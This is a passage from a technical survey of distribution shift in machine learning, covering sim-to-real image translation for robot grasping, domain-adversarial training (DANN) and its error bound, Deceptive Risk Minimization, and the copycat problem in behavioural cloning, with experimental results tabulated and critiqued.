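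In the second set-up, an arm on a mobile base picked rubbish out of three adjacent bins. The simulator contained 51 models of everyday objects such as bottles and coffee cups. Each test had 108 attempts. In these experiments, and in further tests with the metal bin, the policy learned from both real attempts and translated images.

| Set-up | Real attempts used in training | Without RL-CycleGAN | With RL-CycleGAN |
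|---|---|---|---|
| Metal bin | 5,000 | 15% | 75% |
| Metal bin | 28,000 | 16% | 86% |
| Metal bin | 580,000 | 87% | 94% |
| Centre bin only | 3,000 | 13% | 72% |
| Centre bin only | 5,000 | 12% | 76% |
| Centre bin only | 10,000 | 10% | 84% |
| Centre bin only | 80,000 | 36% | 95% |
| All three bins, varied positions | 80,000 | 33% | 93% |

The metal-bin baseline, trained without RL-CycleGAN, used only real data, so part of the improvement may come from having any simulated practice. The three-bin baseline also included untranslated simulated images, so it is the better test of translation. The choice of translator mattered less with plenty of data. GraspGAN reached 89% on the metal bin with 580,000 real attempts.

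Another ablation varied the weight of the real data when training the final policy. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.1 raised success from 66% to 72% with 3,000 real attempts, and doubling it raised success from 91% to 95% with 80,000. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Grasping, pushing and opening doors

RetinaGAN's grasping test required the robot to pick a particular cup, can or bottle from a cluttered bin. In 90 real attempts each, policies trained only in simulation succeeded 19% of the time with plain images, 41% with randomized ones, 68% with CycleGAN, 69% with RL-CycleGAN and 80% with RetinaGAN.

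RL-CycleGAN had almost no advantage over CycleGAN here. Ho and colleagues suggest this may be because its Q-values came from the old task of grasping anything. For that task, it doesn't matter much whether an object is a can or a bottle, so the Q-values did little to make the generator preserve the difference. They describe RetinaGAN's lead as more than two standard deviations, but that figure includes the uncertainty in only one of the two success rates. With both included, the lead is about 1.7 standard deviations.

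They then reused the same generator, without any new real data, for a robot that had to push a bottle to within five centimetres of a target without knocking it over. The policy trained on ordinary simulated images succeeded in 90% of simulated attempts but failed in all ten real ones. The policy trained on RetinaGAN's images succeeded in nine of ten real attempts. Translation clearly helped, but nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. There was also no comparison with plain CycleGAN, so we can't tell whether the object detector was responsible for the improvement.

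A third task was to open conference-room doors, which looked nothing like the detector's training images of recyclable rubbish. The detector could confidently detect only the robot's arm. RetinaGAN still preserved the doors and the structure of the rooms, while CycleGAN distorted them so much that the researchers considered its policies too dangerous to test. In 30 attempts, a policy trained on real demonstrations and RetinaGAN's images succeeded 77% of the time, hardly better than the 75% for real demonstrations and untranslated simulation. Combining images from three separately trained generators raised this to 93%, or 97% when the policy used no real demonstrations. The variety of lighting and colours in the combined images may have helped as much as their realism.

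Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2022) later used RetinaGAN on a much larger scale in *PI-QT-Opt*. They trained kitchen robots for up to 297 tasks, such as moving one object next to another, using only translated simulation images.

### Randomizing the simulator

*Domain randomization* trains the policy on many versions of each simulated scene, with different textures, colours, lighting and sometimes camera positions. If the variation is wide enough, a real photograph looks like just another version. This method needs no real images or discriminator. It also can't delete a cup or move it to the wrong side, because the simulator draws every version from the same known scene.

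Engineers have to decide what to vary, and they may overlook something the policy relies on. In the two grasping studies, randomization roughly doubled success, from 21% to 37% and from 19% to 41%, but every version of CycleGAN did much better. Scheikl and colleagues briefly tried randomization on their surgical robot and noticed no benefit. These comparisons depend on how well each team chose its variations, so they are better evidence about particular simulators than about randomization in general.

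### Translating real images at run time

Engineers can instead make the robot's real camera images look simulated after deployment. RCAN, from *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018), learns to turn randomized simulated images into one plain style, called the canonical simulation. A simulator can draw the same scene in both styles, so every training image has a known correct output. In deployment, RCAN converts real images to the plain style as if they were more random variations, and the policy receives the converted images.

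With no real data, RCAN reached 70% success on the metal-bin task, compared with 37% for randomization alone. RCAN's success rate rose to 91% after 5,000 practice grasps on the real robot, and to 94% after 28,000. RL-CycleGAN performed similarly, reaching 90% with 5,000 recorded attempts and 5,000 new ones, and 94% with 5,000 recorded and 10,000 new. If the real surroundings change, engineers using RCAN can retrain the translator and keep the policy. But the robot has to translate every image while it works, which can be too slow when the translator is much larger than the policy.

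A translator used in deployment resembles Christiano's censor, and its mistakes have immediate consequences. If it deletes a cup during training, the policy learns from one bad example among many, but the same mistake during deployment keeps the robot from seeing an object that is really there.

Run-time translation works well when the images are simple and engineers can collect exact pairs of real and simulated ones. In *Tactile Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Real-to-Sim Image Translation* (2021), Church, Hadsell and colleagues used a soft artificial fingertip with an internal camera that films markers as the skin bends. They pressed the real and simulated fingertips against the same shapes in the same positions, collecting 5,000 training pairs for each of three data sets. They trained the translator to turn the camera's image into a simulated map of how deeply the object pressed into the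 skin.

Policies trained only in simulation transferred to the real robot in four of five tasks. The fingertip followed the edges of unfamiliar shapes with an average error of 1.1 to 1.6 millimetres and rolled ball bearings to a target in 100 consecutive trials. It also followed curved surfaces and pushed objects along set paths. The fifth task, balancing a pole, needed movements that the real arm couldn't make.

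This translator deliberately discards information about *shear*, the sideways stretching of the skin, which the markers also show but the simulator doesn't model. Church and colleagues slid the real fingertip around at random while collecting data, so that the translator learned to ignore shear. This works for following an edge, but a robot hand might need shear information to detect when a glass starts to slip.

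The surgical study is less encouraging. Scheikl and colleagues trained a robot to grasp a silicone sheet, standing in for soft tissue, and pull it aside to reveal a marker. They tested it on the real robot from 32 starting positions in four ways:

| Images used to train the policy | Images the policy received on the real robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated images that tracked the real arm | 32 |
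| Translated by DCL | Translated images that tracked the real arm | 25 |
| Translated by DCL | Real camera images | 16 |
| Translated by DCL | Real camera images passed through the translator | 13 |

The last row shows a different kind of run-time translation from RCAN's. The translator had also learned to leave real photographs unchanged, and the researchers hoped it would even out differences in lighting. They take the drop from 16 to 13 as evidence that translation loses useful information. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, although the robot also spent more time in contact with the tissue, averaging 18 steps per attempt instead of 15.

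### New viewpoints and video models

A discriminator can also push the generator to remove variety that engineers want to keep. Suppose all the real photographs come from one fixed camera, but the robot must still work if someone moves the camera. Engineers can simulate many camera positions, but the discriminator can recognise every unfamiliar viewpoint as simulated. The generator then lowers its loss by redrawing each scene as the fixed camera would see it.

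*Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (Coholich, Wit and colleagues, 2026) solves this by restricting what the discriminator sees. Its method, MANGO, shows the discriminator only small patches from random places in the image, each rotated by a random angle. The discriminator can still judge textures and colours but can't easily identify the viewpoint. MANGO also compares patches in the original and the translation, and uses segmentation masks to preserve the boundaries between objects. By a standard measure of image similarity, CycleGAN's translations of images from varied viewpoints were further from real photographs than the untranslated simulated images were, while MANGO's were much closer.

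The researchers tested policies on a real arm after moving the camera to three new positions. All the policies learned from 150 human demonstrations filmed by the fixed camera, and most also learned from additional images. The table gives successes out of 30 for each task.

| Additional images | Pick up can | Stack cups | Close laptop | Stack blocks | Total out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 26 |
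| Simulated | 14 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 48 |
| Simulated and randomized | 19 | 5 | 25 | 3 | 52 |
| MANGO | 17 | 13 | 22 | 11 | 63 |
| VISTA | 23 | 8 | 29 | 18 | 78 |

MANGO did better than untranslated simulation on all four tasks, but randomization beat it on two of them. VISTA did best overall. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to show the scene in a real photograph from another viewpoint. VISTA therefore needs no simulator, but it can't supply movements that nobody has demonstrated. It is also about 2,700 times slower than MANGO. Coholich and colleagues estimate that its diffusion model would take 435 hours on a graphics processor to expand a typical data set of 180,000 images.

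Other recent systems translate whole videos and specify in advance what the video model must keep. *CRAFT* (2026) reduces a simulated video to the outlines of the robot and objects, then gives them to a diffusion model with a real reference photograph and a written instruction. *RoboRender* (2026) supplies the distance to every visible surface and a separate video of the robot, and the model generates textures, backgrounds and distracting objects. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) first randomizes the simulator, then applies a ready-made video model, Cosmos Transfer. All three keep the simulator's record of the robot's actions, and *RoboRender* reports strong results on real robots without using any real training data.

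The choice of input determines which content survives the rewriting. A map of distances preserves the shape and position of a medicine pack, but it is identical for packs stamped June 2026 and July 2026. If nothing else specifies the date, a video model could show either one, and the label "dispense" might end up on an expired pack. Sharp enough outlines might preserve the digits, but they would lose the colour of a tablet.

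### Wrong physics and missing situations

Realistic images don't correct a simulator's physics. Suppose simulated cups are too light, so that a loose grip holds them. A perfect translator would produce a realistic image of the loose grip, which the simulator would still record as a success. Checking Q-values doesn't help, since the networks learn from the simulator's outcomes, in which the loose grip succeeds. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only the visual gap, and suggest that closing the physical one would require adapting whole sequences of images and actions. A video model that preserves the simulated motion also keeps its physical errors.

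In the touch experiments, Church and colleagues found pushing the hardest task to perform accurately, probably because the simulator only approximated friction and the soft fingertip. Delays in the real control system also exaggerated a wobble in the edge-following policy. In the surgical study, two policies controlled the real arm while receiving simulated images. The policy trained on plain simulated images succeeded from all 32 positions, so the simulator's physics was accurate enough for that policy. The policy trained on translated images succeeded from only 25, although both had succeeded every time in simulation. Training on translated images seems to have made it less able to cope with physical differences between the simulator and the real arm.

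Translation also can't supply the right response to a situation that the simulator never produces. If people sometimes reach into the real bins and no simulated scene includes a hand, the discriminator can use hands to recognise real photographs. Training then pushes the generator to paint hands into simulated scenes. The simulator's record would still reward the robot for closing its gripper, even if that would injure the hand, because the original simulation didn't contain one.

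## Learning features that hide where data came from

A translated image has to look real in every part, even though the policy may use very little of it. Engineers can instead match features, the numbers that a neural network computes from each observation before it outputs an action. If the features have the same distribution in training and deployment, they form an *invariant representation*, and a discriminator that receives only the features can do no better than chance at identifying which setting an observation came from.

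### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known way to learn such features comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their method, DANN, needs labelled training observations and unlabelled deployment observations. It trains three networks together:

- an *encoder*, which computes features from an observation,
- a *predictor*, which computes the label or action from the features, and
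- a discriminator, which guesses the observation's origin from the features.

Let L_task be the predictor's average loss on the training observations. Let L_train and L_deploy be the discriminator's average losses on training and deployment observations, where each loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true origin. The objective is

E = L_task − λ (L_train + L_deploy),

where λ sets the importance of hiding the origin. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to lower E, and the discriminator to raise it.

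An encoder that gave every observation the same features would defeat any discriminator, like the row of asterisks in Christiano's scheme. The first term of E, L_task, discourages this because the predictor would have a high loss if its input never varied. But the labels all come from training, so L_task only encourages the encoder to keep information that helps predict labels in training cases.

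### One training step

A single step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of training observations and a batch of deployment observations.
2. The predictor receives the training features and the discriminator receives both sets. Each loss is then calculated.
3. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the networks to find the *gradient* of each loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases.
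4. The predictor and the discriminator each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss.
5. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the predictor's loss and raise the discriminator's.

For an encoder weight w, step 5 is

w ← w − μ (∂L_task/∂w − λ ∂L_D/∂w),

where L_D is the discriminator's total loss and μ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment.

Suppose w determines how strongly today's date affects the pharmacy assistant's features. The date helps the predictor, so ∂L_task/∂w might be −0.2, and it helps the discriminator even more, so ∂L_D/∂w might be −0.5. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the step lowers w by 0.03, which weakens the date's effect on the features. If λ is 0.1 instead, the step raises w by 0.015 and strengthens that effect. The gradients don't show whether the date is a distraction or something the assistant will need in September.

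Step 5 would normally require special code, because standard training software lowers every loss. Ganin and Lempitsky had already solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) by putting a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes features forwards unchanged but multiplies the gradient passing back to the encoder by −λ. Ordinary training then lowers the discriminator's loss while pushing the encoder to raise it. After training, engineers deploy only the encoder and predictor.

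Ganin and colleagues first demonstrate DANN on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label. The 300 deployment points come from the same crescents rotated by 35°. An ordinary network classifies the training points accurately but makes mistakes on the rotated ones. DANN classifies both sets perfectly, and its features for the deployment points are spread evenly among those for the training points.

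### The upper bound behind the method

DANN is based on a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2006. Choose a class of predictors, and let h be any member of it. Let h* be the member whose training and deployment error rates have the smallest sum, and call that sum β. Finally, let d be the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the pair disagrees in training and how often it disagrees in deployment. Then

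deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + d + β.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, whenever h is wrong about a deployment case, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the deployment error of h is at most that of h* plus their rate of disagreement in deployment. Second, that rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement in training. Third, whenever the two disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors. When engineers estimate the terms from samples, the bound also includes a margin that shrinks as the samples grow.

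A discriminator can estimate d without any labels. Suppose it classifies a case as "deployment" whenever two predictors disagree on it, and half its test cases come from each setting. For the pair of predictors whose disagreement rate differs most between the settings, its accuracy is (1 + d)/2. If the best such discriminator is 55% accurate, d is 0.10. With a training error of 2% and a β of 3%, the deployment error could then be at most 15%. A weak discriminator would underestimate d, so Ganin and colleagues say the discriminator must be able to represent every rule the predictor can.

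Once an encoder is used, all the terms refer to predictors that see only the encoder's features. DANN reduces the training error and is designed to reduce d, but it does not control β, which nobody can calculate without deployment labels.

### How the third term can grow

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simple example that the encoder can make β as large as possible, even if some rule worked well in both settings before encoding.

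In their example, each observation is a single number. Training observations are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 for those above −½ and 0 for the rest. Deployment observations are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 for those below 1½ and 0 for the rest. A predictor that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is always right, so β is 0.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every negative number and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But a feature of 0.7 should get the label 1 if it came from training and 0 if it came from deployment. The labels conflict like this at every value, so whatever a predictor outputs for a given value is wrong in exactly one of the two settings. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, which means that β is 1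 and that a predictor that learns the training labels perfectly gets every deployment case wrong.

The encoder has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift. It has done to features what the image generator did to images when it moved every cup to the other side of the bin. DANN's objective would be at its best possible value, because the training error would be zero and the discriminator could do no better than chance. The upper bound on the error rate would still hold, but it would be no lower than 100%.

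An encoder that discarded only what distinguishes the two settings might avoid this mistake and preserve the right labels. But the objective doesn't favor such an encoder, and one powerful enough to hide complicated differences can also match the wrong cases.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers, using three data sets in four combinations of training and deployment. Deployment accuracy rose to a peak in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while training accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to differences between the training and deployment data in how common each digit was, and they prove that matching the features forces some error when such differences exist. An engineer would want to stop training at the peak, but finding it takes labelled deployment data, which DANN is supposed to make unnecessary.

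### Comparisons on realistic shifts

Ganin and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on product reviews, digits and photographs of office objects. Later researchers asked whether invariant features also help with the shifts that developers face in practice. The largest early comparison used WILDS, a collection of ten data sets with shifts such as new hospitals, countries and groups of users. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the data sets and ran more than 600 experiments.

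They tested DANN on six of them. The table compares it with ordinary training, which used only the labelled examples. Higher scores are better.

| Data set | What the score measures | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Recognising animals at new camera sites (F1 score) | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| FMoW | Identifying land use in later satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 34.8% | 34.6% |
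| Camelyon17 | Finding tumours in slides from a new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| PovertyMap | Estimating wealth in new countries (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predicting the activity of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Amazon | Predicting new reviewers' star ratings (accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers) | 54.2% | 53.3% |

DANN scored lower on all six, although the differences on iWildCam and FMoW are negligible. On iWildCam, the unlabelled images also came from different cameras than the test images, so DANN couldn't match its features to the test cameras directly. The Camelyon17 scores varied by seven to nine percentage points between runs, but a gap of almost 14 points is hard to explain by that variation alone.

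DANN also did worse on new cases from familiar settings. Its accuracy on slides from the training hospitals was 86.9%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training, and its correlation for familiar countries was 0.50 instead of 0.66. Hiding the origin evidently made the task harder to learn, perhaps because some features that distinguish hospitals or countries also help with finding tumours or estimating wealth.

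The unlabelled slides did contain useful information. SwAV, which first learns features by grouping similar unlabelled images and then learns the task from labelled ones, reached 91.4% at the new hospital. Sagawa and colleagues also ruled out a faulty version of DANN by checking their code on a standard test in which networks learn from photographs of objects and then classify sketches. DANN beat ordinary training on that test.

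More recent comparisons are smaller and their results are mixed. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes tests on Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The networks learned from scratch on one source and classified pictures from another. Over the six combinations, accuracy averaged 15% with ordinary training and 29% with DANN. Most of the gain came from two of them:

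| Training and test sources | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| SLR to webcam | 28.9% | 63.4% |
| Webcam to SLR | 31.3% | 67.5% |
| Amazon to webcam | 10.1% | 16.4% |
| Amazon to SLR | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| SLR to Amazon | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 6.0% | 9.6% |

The webcam and SLR pictures show similar objects in similar surroundings, so hiding the camera's effects removes most of the difference between them. Amazon's pictures differ in much more than the camera, and DANN gained only about three points on average in the four combinations that involve them. On six combinations from Office-Home, a harder collection, ordinary training averaged 9.7% and DANN 9.3%. Networks usually start from weights learned on millions of other images and then score far higher than any of these results, so the results are weak evidence of how much DANN would help in a finished system.

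*MASH-Bench* (2026) evaluates classifiers that rate the risk of mass shootings. On data from one source absent from training, the ordinary classifier recognised none of the cases in the highest risk category. DANN recognised 28% of them on average, while the other two adaptation methods recognised none, but most of DANN's warnings were false alarms.

Newer methods have also overtaken DANN. In *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025), DANN's accuracy averaged 63.1% over twelve combinations of image sources, while three later methods averaged between 65.6% and 72.4%. Researchers still use DANN, mainly as a point of comparison. *EmoPhone* (2026), for example, includes it among the standard methods for recognising emotions from phone and wearable sensors. WILDS is also still in use, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses two of its data sets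 to test a method that reweights several training sources instead of requiring invariant features.

The Office-31 results show that DANN can help a great deal when the two settings differ mostly in appearance. The WILDS results show that it can also do considerable harm, and the recent results, including those on Office-31, don't overturn that finding. An engineer can't tell from low discriminator accuracy whether DANN has helped or hurt, so a team that wants to use it needs at least a small labelled sample from deployment to check.

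### Matching the training data to itself

DANN needs deployment observations before deployment begins, though these can be unlabelled. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) proposes a method, DRM, that doesn't need them. Training data often changes while people collect it, for example because the light in a laboratory shifts during the day or someone replaces a table. Developers usually shuffle the data, which destroys the evidence of these changes. DRM keeps the data in the order it was collected and trains an encoder so that a distribution-shift detector detects no change in the sequence of features. The hope is that features that hide the small changes in training will also hide larger changes of the same kind in deployment.

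The detector examines the features one at a time, in four stages.

**Conformity score.** When the t-th observation arrives, the detector calculates a score for every observation so far, including the new one. The score of observation i is the distance from its features to the nearest other features:

αᵢ = min over j ≠ i of distance(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)),

where φ is the encoder. The distance depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers. It is 0 if they point in the same direction. A high score therefore means that an observation resembles none of the others.

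**P-value.** The detector then ranks the newest score among all t scores:

p = (number of scores below αₜ + ξ × number of scores equal to αₜ) / t,

where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the new score is higher than 90 of 100 scores, p is slightly above 0.9. As long as the distribution of features stays the same, the newest observation is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If somebody changes the table and the features reflect its colour, the next few observations will have unusually high p-values.

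A single high p-value doesn't prove that the distribution has changed, so the detector accumulates evidence with a betting martingale, which works like a gambler betting on a change. In a simple version, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by p + ½ after each observation. Without a shift, this factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to win. If p were 0.9 every time, the factor would be 1.4 and the money would exceed 100 units after 14 observations. When there is no shift, the probability that the money ever exceeds 1/a is at most a, so a detector that raises the alarm at 100 units has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

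**Combined loss.** DRM adds the gambler's money to the ordinary training loss:

average task loss + λ × average of Sₜ,

where Sₜ is the money after observation t. Ranks and minimums change in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so Majumdar replaces them with smooth approximations. The encoder can then lower the second term by removing whatever allows the gambler to win, while the first term preserves what the task needs.

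For concept shift, the detector compares each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label. This is consistent with the point that filtering can't help with a pure concept shift, because only one cue changes its relation to the label in Majumdar's tests. Once the encoder hides that cue, the relation between the remaining content and the label is stable.

### Experiments with misleading colours

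The first experiment uses 2,000 training examples with two numbers each. The sign of the first number gives the right label 75% of the time, in both the training and test data. The sign of the second always agrees with the label at the start of training, but the agreement falls steadily to 70% by the end, and it is 10% in the test data. A rule based on the second number alone would therefore score about 85% in training and 10% on the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way relied heavily on the second number and failed badly on the test data.

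Majumdar writes that DRM nearly matched the 75% that the first number allows. The results in an appendix are less favourable. Averaged over five runs, the chosen settings scored 70% in training and 63% in the test. With the penalty weight λ at a fiftieth of its chosen value, the scores were 67% and 72%, and at a fifth they were 74% and 57%. Across all the settings in the appendix, test scores ranged from 51%, close to guessing, to 72%. The setting with the best training score had one of the poorer test scores, so an engineer without deployment labels couldn't have used training performance to find the best setting.

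The second test uses 2,000 images of handwritten digits, which the network has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape again allows at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of the first half of the training data, 60% of the second half and 10% of the test data. With ordinary training, the network relied almost entirely on colour. With DRM, it learned features that separated the digits by label and were nearly the same whether a digit was red or green.

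DRM and *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) had very similar accuracy. IRM looks for features on which a single predictor is the best possible one in every known training environment. Unlike IRM, DRM could be trained without specifying that the colours changed halfway through. This is an advantage where conditions change gradually, as in the first test, because there are no separate environments to give to IRM.

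In the third test, a simulated robot arm learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block into a bowl. The blue and green shades of the table and bowl changed slightly after the first 100 demonstrations and again after the next 100. During testing, the table's green component was more than twice its highest value in training, while the bowl's was only slightly above its highest. The detector reacted soon after the first colour change when given the raw images or the features from ordinary training, but it didn't react to DRM's features. The ordinary policy was nearly perfect in training but much worse with the new colours, while DRM's policy remained reliable.

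In this task, Majumdar applied DRM only to the network that located the bowl. The block was always red, so the new colours didn't affect the network that located it. All three tests are small, and in each Majumdar chose a change in deployment that exaggerated or reversed one already present in training.

### Do shifts in collection foreshadow deployment?

DRM's success depends on that last condition. Majumdar points out that the robot's training colours varied only in their blue and green components. An encoder that ignored blue and green but responded to red would satisfy the detector, but the policy could still fail on a reddish table.

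Varying the right components isn't always enough. Majumdar describes another version of the task, in which the bowl is mostly blue and the table mostly green. Halfway through training, both shift slightly towards the other's colour, but the bowl's green component always stays below 0.3 and its blue component above 0.3. A network could identify the bowl by those two limits, and the resulting feature would look the same throughout training. If the test has a green bowl on a blue table, the network would mistake the table for the bowl. The detector would not have ruled out this feature, because the two colours never changed places in training.

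Majumdar also proves that if a sufficiently efficient detector can't tell from the features when training ends and deployment begins, the error rates in training and deployment must be close. But the result covers only deployment data that wouldn't trigger the detector, and DRM can check that condition only on training data. The result therefore replaces β, which engineers can't measure, with another assumption they can't check in advance.

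An encoder may also learn features that pass a detector based only on nearest neighbours but leave a difference that another method would find. Majumdar suggests training the detector along with the encoder, as DANN does. The detector would have to be fast, since comparing every observation with every other becomes slow for long sequences. The current version uses samples of 200 to 1,000 observations, which could miss changes that affect only a few cases.

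Changes during collection can also matter to the task. Suppose nobody reaches into a robot's bins until the last week of demonstrations, when the human demonstrator starts stopping the arm whenever a hand appears. Features representing the hand would look new and could trigger the detector, so the penalty would reward hiding them even though the task loss rewards keeping them. With only a few such demonstrations and a large λ, the robot could learn to ignore hands. Christiano's censor might hide the first recall notice for a similar reason.

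The pharmacy assistant could learn the faulty rule if collection ends too early. Today's date advances over the March training cases, so DRM would push the encoder to hide it. The encoder could still keep a feature that records whether a pack is stamped March 2026 or later. That feature predicts every March label correctly, and its distribution stays the same all month if the mix of packs does, so the assistant could learn the rule without triggering the detector. Collecting cases until the end of April would expose the rule, because packs stamped March 2026 would have expired by then. Ordinary training would then penalise the assistant for getting those packs wrong, even without a shift detector.

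## Removing misleading cues from imitation data

In most of the examples so far, something outside the agent caused the shift, such as a new camera or a new month. An agent that acts over many steps also changes its own observations. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. The policy learns from observations that resulted from the expert's actions, but in deployment its own actions affect what it observes. A good driver rarely lets the car drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering away from it. If a cloned policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations it knows, it has a 37% chance of staying within them for 100 steps. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once the policy is in control.

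### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. The policy receives the last few camera frames, which show whether the car is moving and so reveal the previous action. Suppose the expert brakes for the first 50 steps of a 100-step recording and drives for the rest. If the car was already braking when the recording began, a policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right at 99 of the 100 steps. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so after braking once it keeps braking and the car never moves.

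This is the *copycat problem*, which Wen and colleagues expect when an expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous action. The right response to a green light is the same in training and deployment, so the shift between them is a covariate shift. But the relation between the previous action and the right one changes, because an expert who was braking a moment ago usually still has a reason to brake, while a policy stuck braking doesn't.

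The copycat problem is a form of *causal confusion*, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead, so covering the dashboard would make it drive better. In a test the paper cites, which used a realistic driving game, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

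Ordinary validation can't catch the problem, because held-out demonstrations contain the same shortcut. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that the training and validation losses are both low, so the problem isn't overfitting.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, leaving only joint positions in each frame, and trained clones of an expert using the two latest frames. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was lower on the clones' actions than on the experts' in all six tasks, by a factor of about 3 for the half cheetah, 5 for a two-legged walker and 38 for the humanoid. Clones whose actions were unusually predictable also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One walker kept its right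 knee extended until it fell over, and some half cheetahs never started moving.

### Searching for the real causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy doesn't require anyone to know which cue is misleading. They describe each observation by n separate features and use a *mask*, a list of n zeros and ones, to determine which features the policy can use. They train one network on the demonstrations with a new random mask each time, so it learns a policy for every mask. Since 30 features allow about a billion masks, too many to test one by one, the robot tries only some of these policies, and the algorithm estimates from the rewards how much each feature helps or hurts. Alternatively, an expert can label the situations on which the policies disagree most.

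The researchers added a misleading cue, the previous action, to the observations in five tasks. In two simple control tasks, tens of practice episodes were enough to find the right mask. In the video games Pong and UpNDown, the method performed as well as a policy trained without the cue, but asking the expert didn't work for any of the games.

The method also depends on features that separate causes from distractions. When the researchers mixed together the features of one task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with practice episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

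### Hiding only the excess

Wen and colleagues assume that the misleading cue is the previous action, and try to remove it from the policy's features. Removing it completely would also remove most of the information needed to predict the next action, because the two actions are usually the same. This is a problem for the obvious method, which trains an encoder against an adversary that predicts the previous action, much as DANN trains one against a discriminator.

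The *target-conditioned adversary* predicts the previous action from the features and the correct next action. The next action already gives it some information about the previous one, so the encoder gains only by hiding what else the features reveal about the previous action.

In an example with 20 driving steps, half have a red light and half have a green one, and the previous action matches the right next action in 18 of them. The encoder minimises the policy's error rate minus twice the adversary's error rate. The table shows four possible sets of features.

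| What the features contain | Policy's error | Plain adversary's error | Target-conditioned adversary's error | Score, plain | Score, target-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 10% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| The light | 0% | 10% | 10% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The previous action | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The encoder gets the lowest, and therefore best, score against the plain adversary by discarding everything, even though this leaves the policy with no information from the observation. When the adversary is target-conditioned, the encoder scores best by keeping the light and discarding the previous action.

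The full method adds an *information bottleneck*, which makes every feature costly to transmit. For each feature, the encoder E outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the policy's second part, F, receives a random draw e from that normal distribution. The cost of one feature is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and costs nothing, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is precise and costs about 3.8. With D as the adversary, aₜ as the expert's next action and aₜ₋₁ as the previous one, the objective is

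min over E, F; max over D: average of [L(F(e), aₜ) + λ × cost − α L(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)],

where L is the squared prediction error and the cost adds up all the features. Wen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and α to 2. They first trained the encoder against the adversary, then added the bottleneck.

### Rewards on six tasks

The table gives average rewards over five training runs. The second and third rows show ordinary cloning, and the fourth shows de Haan and colleagues' method, given 100 interactions with the environment. That method couldn't run on the ant or the humanoid because their observations have too many dimensions. The next three rows show the full method with parts removed.

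| Method | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,780 | 4,963 | −10 | 2,428 | 1,336 |
| One frame | 1,300 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 | −38 |
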